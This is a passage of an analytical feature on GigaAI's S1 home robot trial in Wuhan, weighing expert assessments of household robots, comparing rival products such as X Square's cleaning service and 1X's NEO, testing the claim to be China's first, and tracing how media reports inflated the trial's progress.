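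Data is another reason, according to the text, because furniture malls have particular advantages in the variety and security of data, and what the robots encounter there will help GigaAI's world model understand homes. Collecting data is certainly simpler in a mall, where nobody lives. The argument also suggests that the company knows how awkward it is to collect data from families.

The article calls the mall a transfer station on the way to the home. On a generous reading, GigaAI is adding a training ground and a sales channel while the robots continue working in 光谷之寓. It could also mean that progress in homes was slower than the company had hoped. The article's omission of the family trial favours the second reading. It appeared on 25 August, well into the quarter in which applications for the trial were due to open, and a promotional article about bringing robots into ordinary homes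 would have been the obvious place to invite families to apply.

By early December 2026 there was no public report that the family trial had begun or that GigaAI had chosen any families. A delay is more likely than a quiet start in a few homes, because GigaAI has publicised the S1 eagerly and 2,000 hopeful people would have been watching for the announcement.

No results from the community test seem to be public either. GigaAI has not published how many flats in 光谷之寓 have a robot, how many hours the robots work there, or whether any tenant has asked the company to take one back. Shen and Du mention complaints from people who had tried robot housekeeping services, which the article does not name. These people said that robots took more than five minutes to tidy four books, took over ten to fold one garment, and spilled water from a mug. The article does not connect these complaints with the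 S1, though they are easily mistaken for early findings from the test.

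## Experts' assessment of what home robots still lack

Li Yonglu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, an outside scientist cited in Shen and Du's article, says that playing Go or solving mathematical problems can be easier for machines than grasping objects or folding clothes, and that robots still struggle with judgement, understanding and reasoning. He adds that household robots, though unfinished, have made people reconsider the value of housework, because many chores that look simple are among the hardest to automate.

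Li was probably not talking about the S1. Shen and Du took his remarks from Vista, a Chinese magazine, and the remarks don't mention GigaAI, Wuhan or a particular robot. Their article connects the remarks to the S1 only by placing them after Zhu Zheng's comments on messy homes. Its headline also attributes to an expert the view that robots should become more efficient, but Li's remarks as reported don't include this.

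The Vista interview has not been found. One possible source is a Vista article about people who earn money by washing dishes at home to train AI, which 金角财经's *149元请机器人上门保洁，自变量的野心藏不住了* (2026) lists among its references. The subject would fit Li's comment on the value of housework, but whether the article quotes him is unconfirmed.

Li's remarks are therefore best read as a judgement on home robots in general. He is well qualified to make it, since he runs a laboratory that studies physical reasoning, embodied AI and human activity. The laboratory is building what he calls a "reasoning-driven system" for machines in the physical world, so his research is already based on the assumption that reasoning is a large part of what they lack.

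### Moravec's paradox

Li called the problem an example of Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec observed that computers could match adults at intelligence tests or draughts much more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. The AI researchers Rodney Brooks and Marvin Minsky made similar observations in the 1980s.

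Moravec's explanation was that animals have had hundreds of millions of years to evolve sight and movement, so people use these skills without noticing how much work the brain does. Abstract reasoning is recent, and it feels difficult because people are not very good at it.

The history of computing supports the observation. 李建會 recalls in *人工智能的新範式* that Kenneth Appel used three computers in 1976 to prove the four-colour theorem, a problem that had been open for more than a century. The proof took 1,200 hours and about 20 billion logical decisions, at a time when no robot could have cleared a breakfast table.

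The paradox fits robots' difficulty with folding clothes well, but it fits their ability to dance poorly. Somersaults also depend on balance and movement, yet robots learned them before they could reliably put away laundry. The paradox also suggests that reasoning should be relatively easy for robots, but Li lists it among the things they lack.

Both puzzles are easier to explain by looking at what a machine can practise on. Go has fixed rules, so a computer can play against itself millions of times. A simulator can represent a robot's body and a flat floor well enough to teach a somersault. But People's Daily Overseas Edition reported in November that simulated data is a poor substitute for real physical feedback when a robot handles soft objects or touches things in a cluttered scene. Robots also have little to learn from when reasoning about a wet glass near the edge of a table, because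 people rarely write such reasoning down.

This explanation is more hopeful than Moravec's, because developers can collect more practice data but can't repeat evolution. Neither explanation covers the cost of a home robot or the danger of its arm hitting someone.

### The replies of Zhu and Huang

Zhu did not respond to Li directly, but he offered an answer in his interview with Shen and Du, where he said that the mess of real homes is the reason to send an unfinished robot into them. He also contrasted dancing robots, which can practise in simulation, with household robots, which have to understand a room.

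*有了工牌的机器人，什么时候真正“顶班”* (孟, 2026) describes a robot from the company 灵御智能 that hands food samples to customers in a Beijing supermarket. A person controls it remotely for 40 minutes, and then it dances on its own for half an hour.

That supports Zhu's claim that useful work is harder than dancing, but specialists disagree about whether an unfinished robot belongs in somebody's home. Xu Huazhe, an assistant professor at Tsinghua University who founded the company 破壳机器人, told Fang and colleagues that home data is the best ground for developing general intelligence because it is disordered and varied. Wu Yuhan, co-founder of 芝诺机器人, told the People's Daily Overseas Edition that the company would start with hotels, laundries and care facilities, where the tasks are clearer, and move into homes later.

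The disagreement depends largely on how much of what a robot learns in a hotel still works in a home. Beds are similar in both, but hotel rooms rarely have a toddler's toys on the floor. If most of the learning carries over, families don't need to put up with the early failures. Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison.

Huang Quanzhou of the Hubei Humanoid Robot Innovation Center was more hopeful. He told China Daily that the free family trial was a key step from laboratories and factories into real households, and that an ageing society and more two-income couples had created strong demand for help at home. A commentary in 人民日报海外版 says China has more than 300 million people over 60, many of them living alone, and a large shortage of carers. This supports his point about demand but doesn't show that the robots can do the work.

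Huang expects humanoids to eventually become as common as refrigerators and washing machines. The comparison is reasonable for prices, which mass production tends to lower, but weaker for ability, because a refrigerator does the same job in every kitchen without having to interpret its surroundings. Huang also has an interest in the project's success. Some launch reports named his centre as a co-developer of the S1, though China Daily quoted him without saying whether or how the centre was involved.

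### Speed

Liu Shaoshan, the embodied AI specialist from Shenzhen, told 人民日报海外版 that the obstacles for home robots are intelligence, safety and reliability, cost, and public trust. He did not list speed, although the users in Shen and Du's article complained mainly about slowness, such as a robot taking ten minutes or more to fold one garment.

Shen and Du attributed these complaints only to "some media reports". The original report has not been found, and the robot remains unidentified. It was probably not the S1, which had been in its test community for only a week and was not offered to the public as a housekeeping service.

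The most likely candidate is the cleaning service that the Shenzhen company X Square Robot (自变量) runs with the household-help platform 58.com. According to 金角财经, a technology blogger who tried it saw the robot get stuck near the front door for ten minutes. It then often paused for a minute or two over a simple movement at the desk. It recognised the shoes but not the shoe cabinet, and later dropped a pillow cover on the floor. The pace is similar to that in Shen and Du's article, but this account does not mention the article's books, garment or spilled water.

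Other reports on the service describe an unfinished product. *149元保洁，机器人先被普通家庭上了一课* (梁, 2026), which is favourable to X Square, warns that the robot may need remote help or stop to "think" halfway through wiping a table. AFP's *AI robot cleaners leave the lab for China's living rooms* (2026) calls such services largely a way for companies to gather data and a novelty for customers.

Most home-robot demonstration videos hide this slowness by playing at twice real speed or more, and some play at four times, according to 量子位's *“天线宝宝”机器人上门做保洁，200元/小时，纯·人工·智能* (2026). The article describes an exception, the American start-up Tau Robotics, which showed its cleaning robots at normal speed while people controlled them remotely. This suggests that much of the delay in other robots comes from the time their software takes to select actions, not from slow motors.

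The only public timing for the S1 is the breakfast that took just under eight minutes. In the company's own August tests, GigaAI's software folded clothes in an average of 75 seconds. That is much faster than ten minutes, but the loads may have been very different.

Slowness may not matter much if the family can leave the robot to work unsupervised while everyone is out. At ten minutes each, 15 garments would take two and a half hours, well within the S1's eight hours of battery life.

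### Reliability

Zhou Baizhen, head of marketing at 灵御智能, told 孟 that at this stage it matters more for a robot to be steady than clever. The company therefore combines autonomy with remote control, like a driver-assistance system that steers while the driver keeps a hand on the wheel. Zhou worries that when makers oversell full autonomy, their customers may later discover that a person had been controlling the robot.

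Some makers are more cautious. At the Shanghai AI conference in July, robots from Fourier and 千寻智能 fetched an apple, put a drink in the refrigerator and placed a bowl in a dishwasher. Staff at both companies told 胡 that the chores were only demonstrations and that they had no plans to put robots in homes for now.

The best recent result in homes outside a robot's training data comes from the American company Figure AI. In September it reported that its robot had fully completed about 56 percent of its attempts to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds in 30 such homes. Liu told 人民日报海外版 that the result still needed independent verification and was clearly short of what a commercial product requires, but he saw it as real progress in generalisation.

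An older experiment had a higher success rate on easier work. Leslie, in *人工智能让机器人变得更聪明*, describes how researchers at New York University tested a wheeled robot called Stretch in ten homes. It learned each task from a few examples and averaged 81 percent success over 109 tasks. Many of these were short, such as opening a door or switching on a light. At that rate, three such tasks in a row would all succeed about 53 percent of the time (0.81³) if the failures were independent. Figure's 56 percent for whole chores may therefore be the better performance.

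GigaAI does not seem to have published a comparable figure for the S1, or a test of how the robot recovers from unexpected situations, an ability Liu says home robots also need.

### Generalisation

Chen Yingying, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, told 房 and colleagues that weak generalisation is the biggest technical obstacle to robots in homes. She gave the example of a half-full glass at the edge of a table. The robot has to recognise the glass and infer that it is fragile, contains liquid and could fall if lightly knocked.

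Ye similarly conceded that a robot can understand an instruction and still be some way from carrying it out. If someone asks for the glass of water on the table, the robot has to locate the glass in three dimensions, choose how hard to grip it, move steadily if it is full, and let go only once the person has hold of it, though the request mentions none of these steps. This is more cautious than Ye's statements to China Daily a few weeks earlier, which were about what the S1 can already do.

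Wu Yiming, founder of the Xi'an company 仝人智能科技, wants a robot that can recognise an unfamiliar cup without training on ten thousand others, and can tell its owner's cup from a guest's. Wang Zhongyuan, head of the Beijing research institute 智源研究院, said the field still lacks a model for understanding and acting in the real world. He considers models built mainly around language inefficient at representing space, physical cause and effect, and movement.

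Ye and Wu disagree about the remedy. Ye wants large amounts of data and software that learns physical regularities from it. According to Ye, GigaAI's world action model matches the results of training on the full data with about a tenth as much. Wu thinks data alone will never produce real intelligence and the field needs a new theory of how to represent the world. In July he said data-driven methods had not yet produced a prominent breakthrough. Figure's result two months later weakens that claim, if it holds up. The best test of the two positions is whether robots' success in unfamiliar homes keeps rising as companies add data.

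The specialists in this feature also tend to stress the problems their own teams work on. Wu's company sells software based on a mathematical description of space, and Ye's develops world models. They may well be right, but their ranking of the obstacles partly reflects their jobs.

Chen Yihao, an associate researcher at Tsinghua, estimated that collecting enough data for a general home robot could take more than a hundred years at the traditional pace. The time depends on how many people collect the data. A skilled operator produces only two to three useful hours of data in an eight-hour day, according to 金角财经, while a general-purpose humanoid is thought to need tens of millions of hours. At 2.5 useful hours a day and 250 days a year, one operator would need 16,000 years to collect ten million hours, so the work would take 160 operators a century or 16,000 operators a year.

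Recording people without a robot is faster. Chen Yihao's team has them do housework wearing lightweight sensors that measure movement and touch, and expects to collect 600,000 hours of recordings in 2026 and 1.5 million in 2027. Software then has to convert human movements into ones a robot can make, and much of the recording may be useless. 金角财经 puts the useful share of headset recordings at 3 to 20 percent. Data is still a serious obstacle, but the hundred years is not a forecast of how long it will remain one.

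There is little evidence of how the S1 itself performs in new surroundings. 房 and colleagues reported that it entered 光谷之寓 on 31 May and could already sort and fold clothes, put away tableware, tidy the kitchen, clear a table and carry things between rooms. This list is longer than the one from early June, but the photographs came from GigaAI, and the article gives no success rates. 房 and colleagues call these real homes but also say that the robots would move into residents' homes in batches from the third quarter, so the earlier tests may have taken place in flats without tenants.

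In *家庭机器人，从科幻到日常的二十年突围战*, 辰纹 describes an experiment by Xu Huazhe in which a grasping robot succeeded 98 percent of the time in the laboratory but less than 65 percent in homes, where it encountered soft clothes and cups of many shapes. The account is second-hand and does not include the number of attempts. Still, nothing published about the S1 rules out a similar drop.

### Safety near people

Sun Tao, a professor at Tianjin University, told 房 and colleagues that humanoids pose two risks in homes. A robot weighing 40 to 45 kilograms can injure someone by falling over, however good its software is. Most humanoid arms also use rigid position control, in which the motors drive the arm to a set point regardless of what is in the way. If the cameras misjudge a position by a few centimetres, the arm can hit the wrong thing with tens of kilograms of force. Sun's team is developing lighter drives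 modelled on muscles and tendons.

A strong robot arm might cause damage if it malfunctions. In a November 2025 lawsuit against Figure AI, Robert Gruendel, the company's former head of product safety, alleged that a malfunctioning Figure 02 robot had cut a gash about six millimetres deep in a steel refrigerator door during internal testing.

Chen Yihao warned that large humanoids that follow preset movements can't sense people or pets approaching from behind or from the side. His centre is developing a pressure-sensitive skin that stops the robot when something touches it, and ultrasonic sensors, similar to a car's parking sensors, that slow it down before contact.

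The S1's wheels and the "compliant control" that Zhu described address some of these concerns, but GigaAI does not seem to have published how much force the robot's arms exert on contact. Ye told 房 and colleagues that safety in ordinary homes needs long testing under real conditions, which the S1 still has to go through.

Even a safe robot may be unwelcome. Sun Bo, chief executive of the robot maker 海百川, told 孟 that old people in a care home strongly disliked large, machine-like robots, partly because they feared they could no longer learn to use something new. The S1's rounded body may help, but the robot is as tall as many of the old people it is meant to live with. Liu sees public trust as a separate problem and wants robots to support human carers without replacing the bonds between people.

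### Cost

GigaAI hopes to halve the S1's hardware cost to less than 100,000 yuan. 灵御智能 already sells its supermarket robot for 100,000 to 200,000 yuan, so the target does not look absurd. Zhou told 孟 that 灵御智能 had saved money by using wheels instead of legs, grippers instead of hands, and software instead of expensive force sensors. But the S1 already has wheels and grippers, so GigaAI will have to save money elsewhere, such as through cheaper components and larger production runs.

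Robots are also easier to justify in a workplace. 合十思维 sells a robot that cleans public toilets for 200,000 to 250,000 yuan. The company says a cleaner costs 110,000 yuan a year, each toilet needs two cleaners, and one robot can serve two or three toilets and replace about 70 percent of the labour. That would save roughly 310,000 to 460,000 yuan a year, enough to pay for the machine in less than a year, not counting repairs.

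Most families don't pay anyone to do their housework, so a home robot would mainly save them time, and only if it worked well. The commentary in 人民日报海外版 quotes an internet user's complaint that a humanoid costing more than 10,000 yuan is less useful at home than a 3,000-yuan robot vacuum.

Remote help could add a running cost. 灵御智能 employs operators who switch between shops on a schedule. If an S1 regularly needed such help, its revenue would have to cover the operators' wages as well as the price of its parts.

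## Other home robots of 2026 and the claim to be first

GigaAI was one of several companies trying to put robots in homes in 2026. Four other projects, three in China and one in the United States, differ in who owns the home, what the robot does there and how much people help it.

| | X Square Robot and 58.com | ShengShu Technology | UBTECH U1 | 1X NEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose home | Paying customers' in Shenzhen and Beijing | Two borrowed flats in Beijing | Buyers', though also businesses | Buyers' in the United States |
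| Chores | Tidying, folding clothes, taking out rubbish | Washing cups, making beds, preparing food | Companionship, hardly any housework | Laundry, dishwasher, plants |
| Human help | A cleaner and an engineer on site, others remotely | A trainer controls the robot | None reported | Remote operators, at least at first |
| Price | 149 yuan for three hours | Not for sale | 119,800 to 990,000 yuan | 20,000 dollars, or 499 a month |
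| Reported results | Slow but sometimes neat work | Practice only, no success rates | 13,361 orders, by the company's count | No confirmed number of deliveries |

### A cleaner and a robot in Shenzhen

A customer who books the Shenzhen service gets a professional cleaner and a wheeled robot for three hours. X Square Robot (2026) called this China's first home-cleaning robot service in its announcement of 18 March.

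Shenzhen Daily's *China’s first domestic cleaning robot enters service in Shenzhen* (2026) describes a visit to Chen Guo's home in the city's Bao'an District. The robot sorted the shoes, cleared toys off the floor, put books from the sofa back in the bookcase and cleaned the cat's litter box. In the bedroom, the robot and a human cleaner each held a corner of the duvet and folded it together. The cleaner also disinfected, removed mites and talked to the customer. The account mentions no problems and seems to come from Chen, who supplied the photograph.

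Reporters who watched the robot themselves were less impressed. *China's X Square Launches Home Cleaning Robot Service in Beijing, Shenzhen* (Hu, 2026) describes a visit that the business news service Yicai booked in May. The robot took about six minutes to arrange four books and seemed to hesitate when something unexpected happened. It could not sweep or mop, although Shenzhen Daily had listed sweeping among its jobs. The service manual limited it to open areas such as living rooms, dining rooms and entrance halls, which would seem to rule out handling Chen's duvet. A poor network connection could make its movements shaky, so part of the control probably runs on a computer outside the home. The four books also match a complaint in Shen and Du's article, so that article very probably concerned X Square's robot.

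AFP watched the robot spend several minutes folding a pair of trousers in a Beijing flat while the cleaner, 56-year-old Lin Meiqiong, scrubbed the floor on her knees. Lin said the robot had reduced her workload a bit. Tan Pei, the customer, had booked it out of curiosity and thought it folded the trousers "quite well".

X Square's managers have described the human help differently. In Shenzhen Daily's *Shenzhen's home-cleaning robot service grabs overseas attention* (2026), the chief operating officer, Yang Qian, contrasted the robot with machines that depend on scripts or remote control. The chief executive, Wang Qian, was more open in 赵's interview, *对话自变量CEO王潜* (2026), saying that when the robot can't do something, it signals to a remote worker, who takes over and then hands control back. Wang compared this to Baidu's robotaxis.

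Wang also said the company hardly needed staff on site any more. Yet a month later a safety supervisor accompanied the robot in Yicai's report, and an engineer helped the robot in AFP's report into the flat. X Square does not seem to have published how often remote workers take over, so outsiders can't tell how much of the tidying the robot does by itself.

The price doesn't reflect the value of the robot's work. According to Liang, the 149 yuan (about 22 dollars) pays for a complete cleaning by a person, and the robot stays off unless the customer agrees to its use. Hu found that a regular cleaner on the same platform costs about the same, so customers in effect get the robot for free. One Shenzhen resident cited a price of 74 yuan in March, perhaps an opening discount.

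X Square has to pay an engineer to come along, so it almost certainly loses money on each visit, but it probably gets useful data in return. When 温 (2026) asked in *机器人进家庭* whether the service was really a data-collection experiment, Gan Ruyi, a partner who heads X Square's algorithm work, insisted that it met the needs of real users. Gan said the robot masks recordings on the device to protect privacy, and accepted that complaints about speed and noise showed room for improvement.

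The number of customers is uncertain. X Square had served just over 50 households by 21 April, according to a Reuters report in Aaj News' *After running and dancing, Chinese robot firms target household chores* (2026), and their main feedback was that the robot was slow and clumsy. The supervisor told Yicai in late May that the service had received more than 400 orders, but two weeks later AFP reported around 200 households. Both figures could be right if many customers were still waiting. In March, one resident had found no free slot for almost two weeks. These orders do not yet amount to demand for cleaning, since most customers, according to the supervisor, were people interested in robots, such as those who make online videos and parents who want their children to see one at work.

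### The training flats in Beijing

ShengShu Technology, a Beijing AI company, has borrowed two furnished flats in a housing block for technology workers, a setting much like 光谷之寓 in Wuhan. 孙 (2026) visited one for Beijing Daily in August and describes, in *为了更好走进真实世界 机器人“安家”社区人才公寓*, a white robot scrubbing a cup at the kitchen counter, controlled by a trainer sitting beside it. When the trainer mimed picking up a bottle of water and holding it out, the robot did the same with a real bottle.

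Under this kind of control, the robot also makes beds, cleans rooms, and puts bread in the oven and arranges it on a plate. ShengShu records the movements to train a *world action model*, a neural network that determines how to carry out an instruction in the surroundings the robot detects. Wang Zeyuan, who is responsible for the project, said that simulation yields plenty of data but little variety. In a laboratory, staff have to hang up white cloth to separate the robots' training areas, while the flats already contain sofas, vases and toothbrush mugs.

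During the visit the robot picked up two small tomatoes and crushed them, then handed the guest flowers as an apology. Wang Qian of X Square argues that robot hardware is largely ready and the brain has not caught up, and Zhu Zheng makes a similar case for GigaAI. But if the trainer was still controlling the robot, as the article implies, the crushed tomatoes are a small piece of evidence that hands are a problem too. A trainer who can't feel how hard the gripper is squeezing will sometimes crush soft food, even if he knows it needs a light grip.

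ShengShu is not offering the robot to families, and 孙 gave no success rates. The flats' owner plans to have robots and residents use them at different times. The project is therefore more like the mock homes at the Hubei Humanoid Robot Innovation Center than either of GigaAI's programmes. It shows that a robot can "move into" an apartment block without working for any of its residents.

### UBTECH's U1, a robot for company

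Families should not expect UBTECH's U1 humanoid robot to wash dishes. UBTECH launched the series on 30 June in three versions. Cheng's *UBTech’s UWorld U1 tests demand for humanoid robots at home* lists them as a "semi-torso" Lite, a full-body Pro and a more mobile Ultra. Prices range from 119,800 yuan (about 17,600 dollars), presumably for the Lite, to 990,000 yuan.

For that money the buyer gets a lifelike machine with 88 joints, more than 300 small facial expressions and skin that senses touch, so it can respond to a hug. UBTECH says its language model recognises over 20 emotional states with more than 90 percent accuracy. The robot can also start a conversation without a wake word, which implies that it has to monitor the room. UBTECH's announcement (2026) lists companionship and emotional support first among its uses and "premium domestic service applications" last, and does not name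 any chores.

UBTECH counted 13,361 orders by the day of the launch. The research firm IDC, which Cheng cites, put worldwide humanoid shipments in 2025 at about 18,000, so UBTECH's orders equal about three quarters of that year's total. By IDC's count, less than 0.8 percent of the 2025 shipments, or fewer than 144 robots, went to private homes.

Even if the figure is accurate, it may be weak evidence of demand from households. UBTECH also markets the U1 for reception desks, tourism, exhibitions and elderly care, and it did not give the share of orders from households or the size of the deposit. A small refundable deposit is a much weaker commitment than a payment of 119,800 yuan. No results from private homes seem to be public.

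UBTECH also promised to donate 100 of the robots in 2026, the same number as in GigaAI's family trial. The planned recipients include old people living alone and, according to Cheng, families who have lost their only child. UBTECH can give a robot the face and voice of a particular person, but it is hard to know whether a copy of a dead child would comfort the parents or make things worse.

Other Chinese companies have also designed home robots for companionship rather than chores. China Daily's *Robotics companies eye homes as potential market* (2026) opens with a robot that is 88 centimetres tall, weighs 15 kilograms and fits in a backpack. These are the dimensions of the Q1 from 上纬新材, which opened general pre-orders in August. In a favourable article, *启元机器人开卖，人形机器人迎来进家庭时刻*, 向 (2026) reports that the company had already taken 210 million yuan in advance payments for its consumer robots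 in the first half of the year. A light, soft robot that talks is easier to make safe than one that carries hot plates, and people won't judge it by how quickly it folds a shirt.

### 1X's NEO and its remote operators

NEO, from the Norwegian-American company 1X, is the closest of the four to the S1 in purpose. *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026) describes it as a soft, slow-moving robot for jobs such as folding laundry, unloading the dishwasher and watering plants. It runs for four hours on a charge, half as long as the S1.

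According to the manufacturer's data in *1X NEO Review (2026)* (Mchunu, 2026), NEO is 1.68 metres tall, one centimetre taller than the S1, and weighs about 30 kilograms. It walks on two legs, and each arm can lift about 8 kilograms. Such figures are missing for the S1.

NEO costs 20,000 dollars, or 499 dollars a month, with a 200-dollar deposit (Mielnik, 2026, *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*). The monthly price is about 3,400 yuan, close to the 3,000 yuan that 未来不远 charges in China. Rent would add up to the purchase price after just over 40 months, by which time the robot may well be out of date.

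It is harder to establish whether anyone has a NEO at home. In July, Mielnik expected it to arrive in American homes at the end of 2026. Mchunu still described it as a pre-order product on 9 October. Two weeks later, Hale's updated buying guide, *Humanoid Robot Price 2026* (2026), presented it as shipping to US homes, and the Russian magazine Компьютерра (2026), in *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом*, said that humanoids had finally come to people's flats. Hale and Mchunu write for small websites, and 1X does not seem to have published delivery figures. Some NEOs had probably reached customers by early December, but the number is unknown.

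The "awkward nuance" in the Russian headline is that a person in a virtual-reality headset controls the robot from elsewhere. ShengShu's trainer works in much the same way from the next chair, but this robot is in the home of someone who has paid for it, and Mielnik noted doubts about privacy.

Operators are also expensive. At an assumed wage of 20 dollars an hour, the whole monthly fee would pay for about 25 hours of an operator's time, or less than an hour a day, with nothing left for the robot itself. 1X can provide operators for a while, just as X Square can send an engineer along with a cleaner, but neither business can grow very large until its robot does most of the work alone.

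In July, 1X presented new hands for NEO that have touch sensors and can control their grip force. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, found the hardware impressive but wrote that NEO still needed reliable autonomy before it could handle everyday chores.

### Was the S1 China's first?

The claim that the S1 is China's first general-purpose humanoid robot for the home depends on how one defines "humanoid", "general-purpose", "home" and "first". It covers only Chinese robots, so it excludes NEO.

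The S1 is a humanoid only if the term doesn't require legs. If two arms on an upright body are enough, X Square's robot also qualifies. It is about 1.6 metres tall, has two arms and wheels, and had been visiting homes in Shenzhen for two months when GigaAI launched the S1. In April, *X Square Robot recruiting families to trial their humanoid* (Li, 2026) used "humanoid" for X Square's next model. GigaAI has to apply the same definition to both companies' robots. 武's Chinese headline avoids the problem by leaving out "humanoid" and calling the S1 the country's first general-purpose household robot, but that claim is broader and easier to refute.

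"General-purpose" could mean that a robot can do most of the housework in a home it has never seen. No robot had managed that when the S1 came out. 环球网's *直面家庭场景考题,自变量发布新一代自研具身智能基础模型WALL-B* (2026) reports that Wang Qian described a typical messy morning, with lost slippers, dirty dishes and a glass of water knocked over by the cat, and said no robot in the world could tidy it all up without remote control. The term could also mean, less strictly, that one machine does several different chores. The S1 does, with its seven subtasks, but so did the robot that sorted Chen Guo's shoes and cleaned the litter box. Or it could describe what the maker is aiming for, but X Square Robot had also used "general-purpose robots" for its household plans by 23 April.

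GigaAI has a better case on the word "home". It designed the S1 as a household product, whereas X Square's robot comes as part of a cleaning service, and X Square also shows its robot arms sorting parcels. But that argument doesn't work against Futuring Robot (未来不远).

Futuring Robot has worked on household robots since 2022 and began paid trials with consumers in the second half of 2025. Gasgoo's *Futuring Robot closes CNY 200 million angel round* reports over 21,238 hours of service in more than 200 households, or roughly 106 hours each. On 9 April 2026, six weeks before the S1's launch, the company presented its F2. Gasgoo's *Futuring Robot Launches Next-Generation Home Robot F2, Starting from 36,000 Yuan* calls it an "all-purpose home robot" that tidies toys and clothes and operates washing machines and dishwashers. By June the company had more than 500 paying households, according to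 its World Robot Conference profile, which also calls it China's first company dedicated to general-purpose household robots for consumers.

These figures come from the company. At the Shanghai conference in July, 胡 watched an F2 open a bottle of cola slowly but with steady arms, and noted that it could not do many chores. The F2 is still the strongest challenge to the S1's claim to be first, because it is Chinese, its maker sells it for many jobs in the home, and it came out earlier. GigaAI's remaining defence is that the F2 may not look human enough to count as a humanoid.

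"First" also needs a verb. The answer changes with what the company is supposed to have done before anyone else.

| First Chinese company to... | Earlier than the S1 |
|---|---|
| show a two-armed robot doing household tasks | Astribot, with its own S1, in 2024 |
| put a household robot into paying homes | Futuring Robot, second half of 2025 |
| send a wheeled, two-armed robot to clean customers' homes | X Square Robot, March 2026 |
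| launch an "all-purpose" home robot with a price | Futuring Robot, 9 April 2026 |
| launch a robot as a "general-purpose humanoid for the home" | No clear earlier case |

The claim therefore holds for the full label but for little else. Other robots are also called world firsts, often in narrowly defined categories. Gasgoo's *X Square Robot Launches First World Unified Model* credits X Square with a "global first" for helping in real homes, although Futuring Robot's paid trials had started months earlier. UBTECH calls the U1 the world's first full-size, mass-produced, "ultra-bionic" humanoid, and 向 calls the small Q1 the world's first robot to let owners design its character.

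### What is different about the Wuhan plan

GigaAI wants the S1 to stay in one home, whereas X Square's robot moves to a different home after each three-hour visit, working in what X Square engineer Hu Bowen called a "completely unfamiliar environment". That is a harder test of generalisation than flats with repeated floor plans. But short visits can't show whether a robot still loads the same dishwasher correctly after two months, or whether a family keeps using it once the novelty wears off.

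Robots that stay in a home also work far more hours. If X Square had completed all 400 orders at three hours each, its robots would have spent 1,200 hours in homes. A hundred S1s working an hour a day would reach that total in 12 days. At that rate, they would need seven months to match the service hours Futuring Robot had already reported.

Long stays are not unique to Wuhan, since Futuring Robot rents its robots by the month. X Square may have planned long stays too. In April it recruited families through a form that asked about pets and room sizes, and its new robots were due to enter selected homes on 25 May, six days before the S1s reached 光谷之寓. No report seems to confirm that they moved in. Wang described the May service to 赵 as paid bookings through an app, so "moving in" may have meant more three-hour visits.

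The number of housework robots placed at once is more unusual. A hundred in one Wuhan community would be close to the total that IDC counted in private homes worldwide in 2025. Futuring Robot's 200 households are hard to reconcile with that total, so IDC may not class the company's robots as humanoids, or the company may move each robot between several homes. Futuring Robot also built up its customers over many months rather than all at once.

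Placing the robots together helps GigaAI tell a faulty robot from faulty software. If a hundred S1s do the same chore in the same week and only one drops plates, that robot probably has a bad gripper. If they all fail at the same kind of microwave, the engineers need to retrain the model. X Square's engineers see a different home each time, so they have to work out whether the robot or the room caused the problem.

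The S1 is also supposed to work without a professional cleaner beside it. Lin scrubs the floor whether or not X Square's robot finishes the trousers, so the customer still gets a clean flat. In the family trial, the family would quickly notice any chore the S1 failed to do, because it would be left for them.

Outsiders currently know more about X Square's robot than about the S1. A journalist can book X Square's robot for 149 yuan, have it work in a flat where it has never been, and time it on a task involving four books. Nobody outside GigaAI seems to have had the chance to test an S1 this way.

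## How Chinese and foreign media reported the trial

Because outsiders could not book an S1, most journalists who wrote about it relied on other journalists' articles. Nearly all the facts came from four Chinese reports: Changjiang Daily's interview with Zhu Zheng in May, and the June articles by the China News Service, the Global Times and China Daily. Other outlets changed the wording as they summarised and translated these reports, and more often than not this made the trial seem further along than it was.

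### The May reports

Changjiang Daily published its interview on 21 May, the day after the launch. The South China Morning Post soon drew on the interview in a broader article on household robots. According to tech360.tv's summary, the Post added a market estimate (41 billion dollars worldwide in 2025, mostly for robot vacuums) and the doubts of two Chinese robot makers. Wang Xingxing, founder of Unitree, had said before the S1 trial that homes had great potential but were challenging at this stage. Guo Renjie, founder of Zeroth, said that homes follow no standard and keep changing.

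The American magazine Fast Company probably worked from the Post's article, because summaries of the two articles list the same six chores from GigaAI's video in the same order, from chopping vegetables to opening curtains. According to Humanoid.guide, Fast Company also linked the project to China's demographic problems and cited cautious outsiders. eWeek repeated the bluntest comment, from Mark Rolston, who said of household humanoids, "It's not gonna do anything. There is no way."

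Fast Company ran a much more confident headline, "China is deploying the first home cleaning humanoid robot butlers". Someone posted the headline with a link on the social network Mastodon, and an AI model turned that one post into a news summary, PulseAugur's *China deploys first home cleaning humanoid robot butlers*. The summary begins by saying that China "has begun deploying" the robots. Zhu had only announced a plan, and nobody involved seems to have checked whether the deployment had started. The small digest ypyl similarly wrote on 25 May that the company "has launched" a programme for Wuhan families.

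### The June reports

China News Service's own page dates 武's report to 6 June, the day after the apartment visit, though it spread on the 7th. By that afternoon the Chinese technology site 快科技 had a shorter, more promotional version of the state agency's report, *全国首个家庭通用机器人登陆武汉：洗碗、叠衣轻松搞定* (2026). In the headline, 快科技 promised that the robot handles dishes and laundry with ease. It kept the specifications and the 100 robots in a community but cut the reporter's visit, the eight-minute breakfast, Shang Dengke's admission about cost and the doubts of Wuhan residents.

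The Global Times published its article at 9.24 that evening. It added the interview with Zhu, the remarks of Li Yonglu and the complaints about slow robots, which made it the most critical of the early reports. Shen and Du dated their chinanews.com source to Sunday, 7 June, a day after Wu's text. This makes it more likely that the agency published a second article.

China Daily followed on the morning of the 8th with its own interviews, and described the trial as still planned, with the robots "set to enter homes". The Star, Malaysia's largest English-language newspaper, reprinted the article that day as *Robot housekeepers set to enter China homes in trial* (2026), and Asia News Network followed on the 9th. Both kept "set to" in the headline.

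Outlets that rewrote the reports misled readers more than those that reprinted them. On 25 May, eWeek reported that Wuhan families would get robots in the first half of 2027. On 7 June, a second eWeek article by the same writer, Aminu Abdullahi, reported that GigaAI "has deployed the first batch of 100" into household environments, without mentioning the family trial or the earlier date. A reader of both articles would have concluded that the company was months ahead of schedule. Interesting Engineering, another technology site, also rewrote the June reports for foreign readers, and the financial blog ZeroHedge republished that version.

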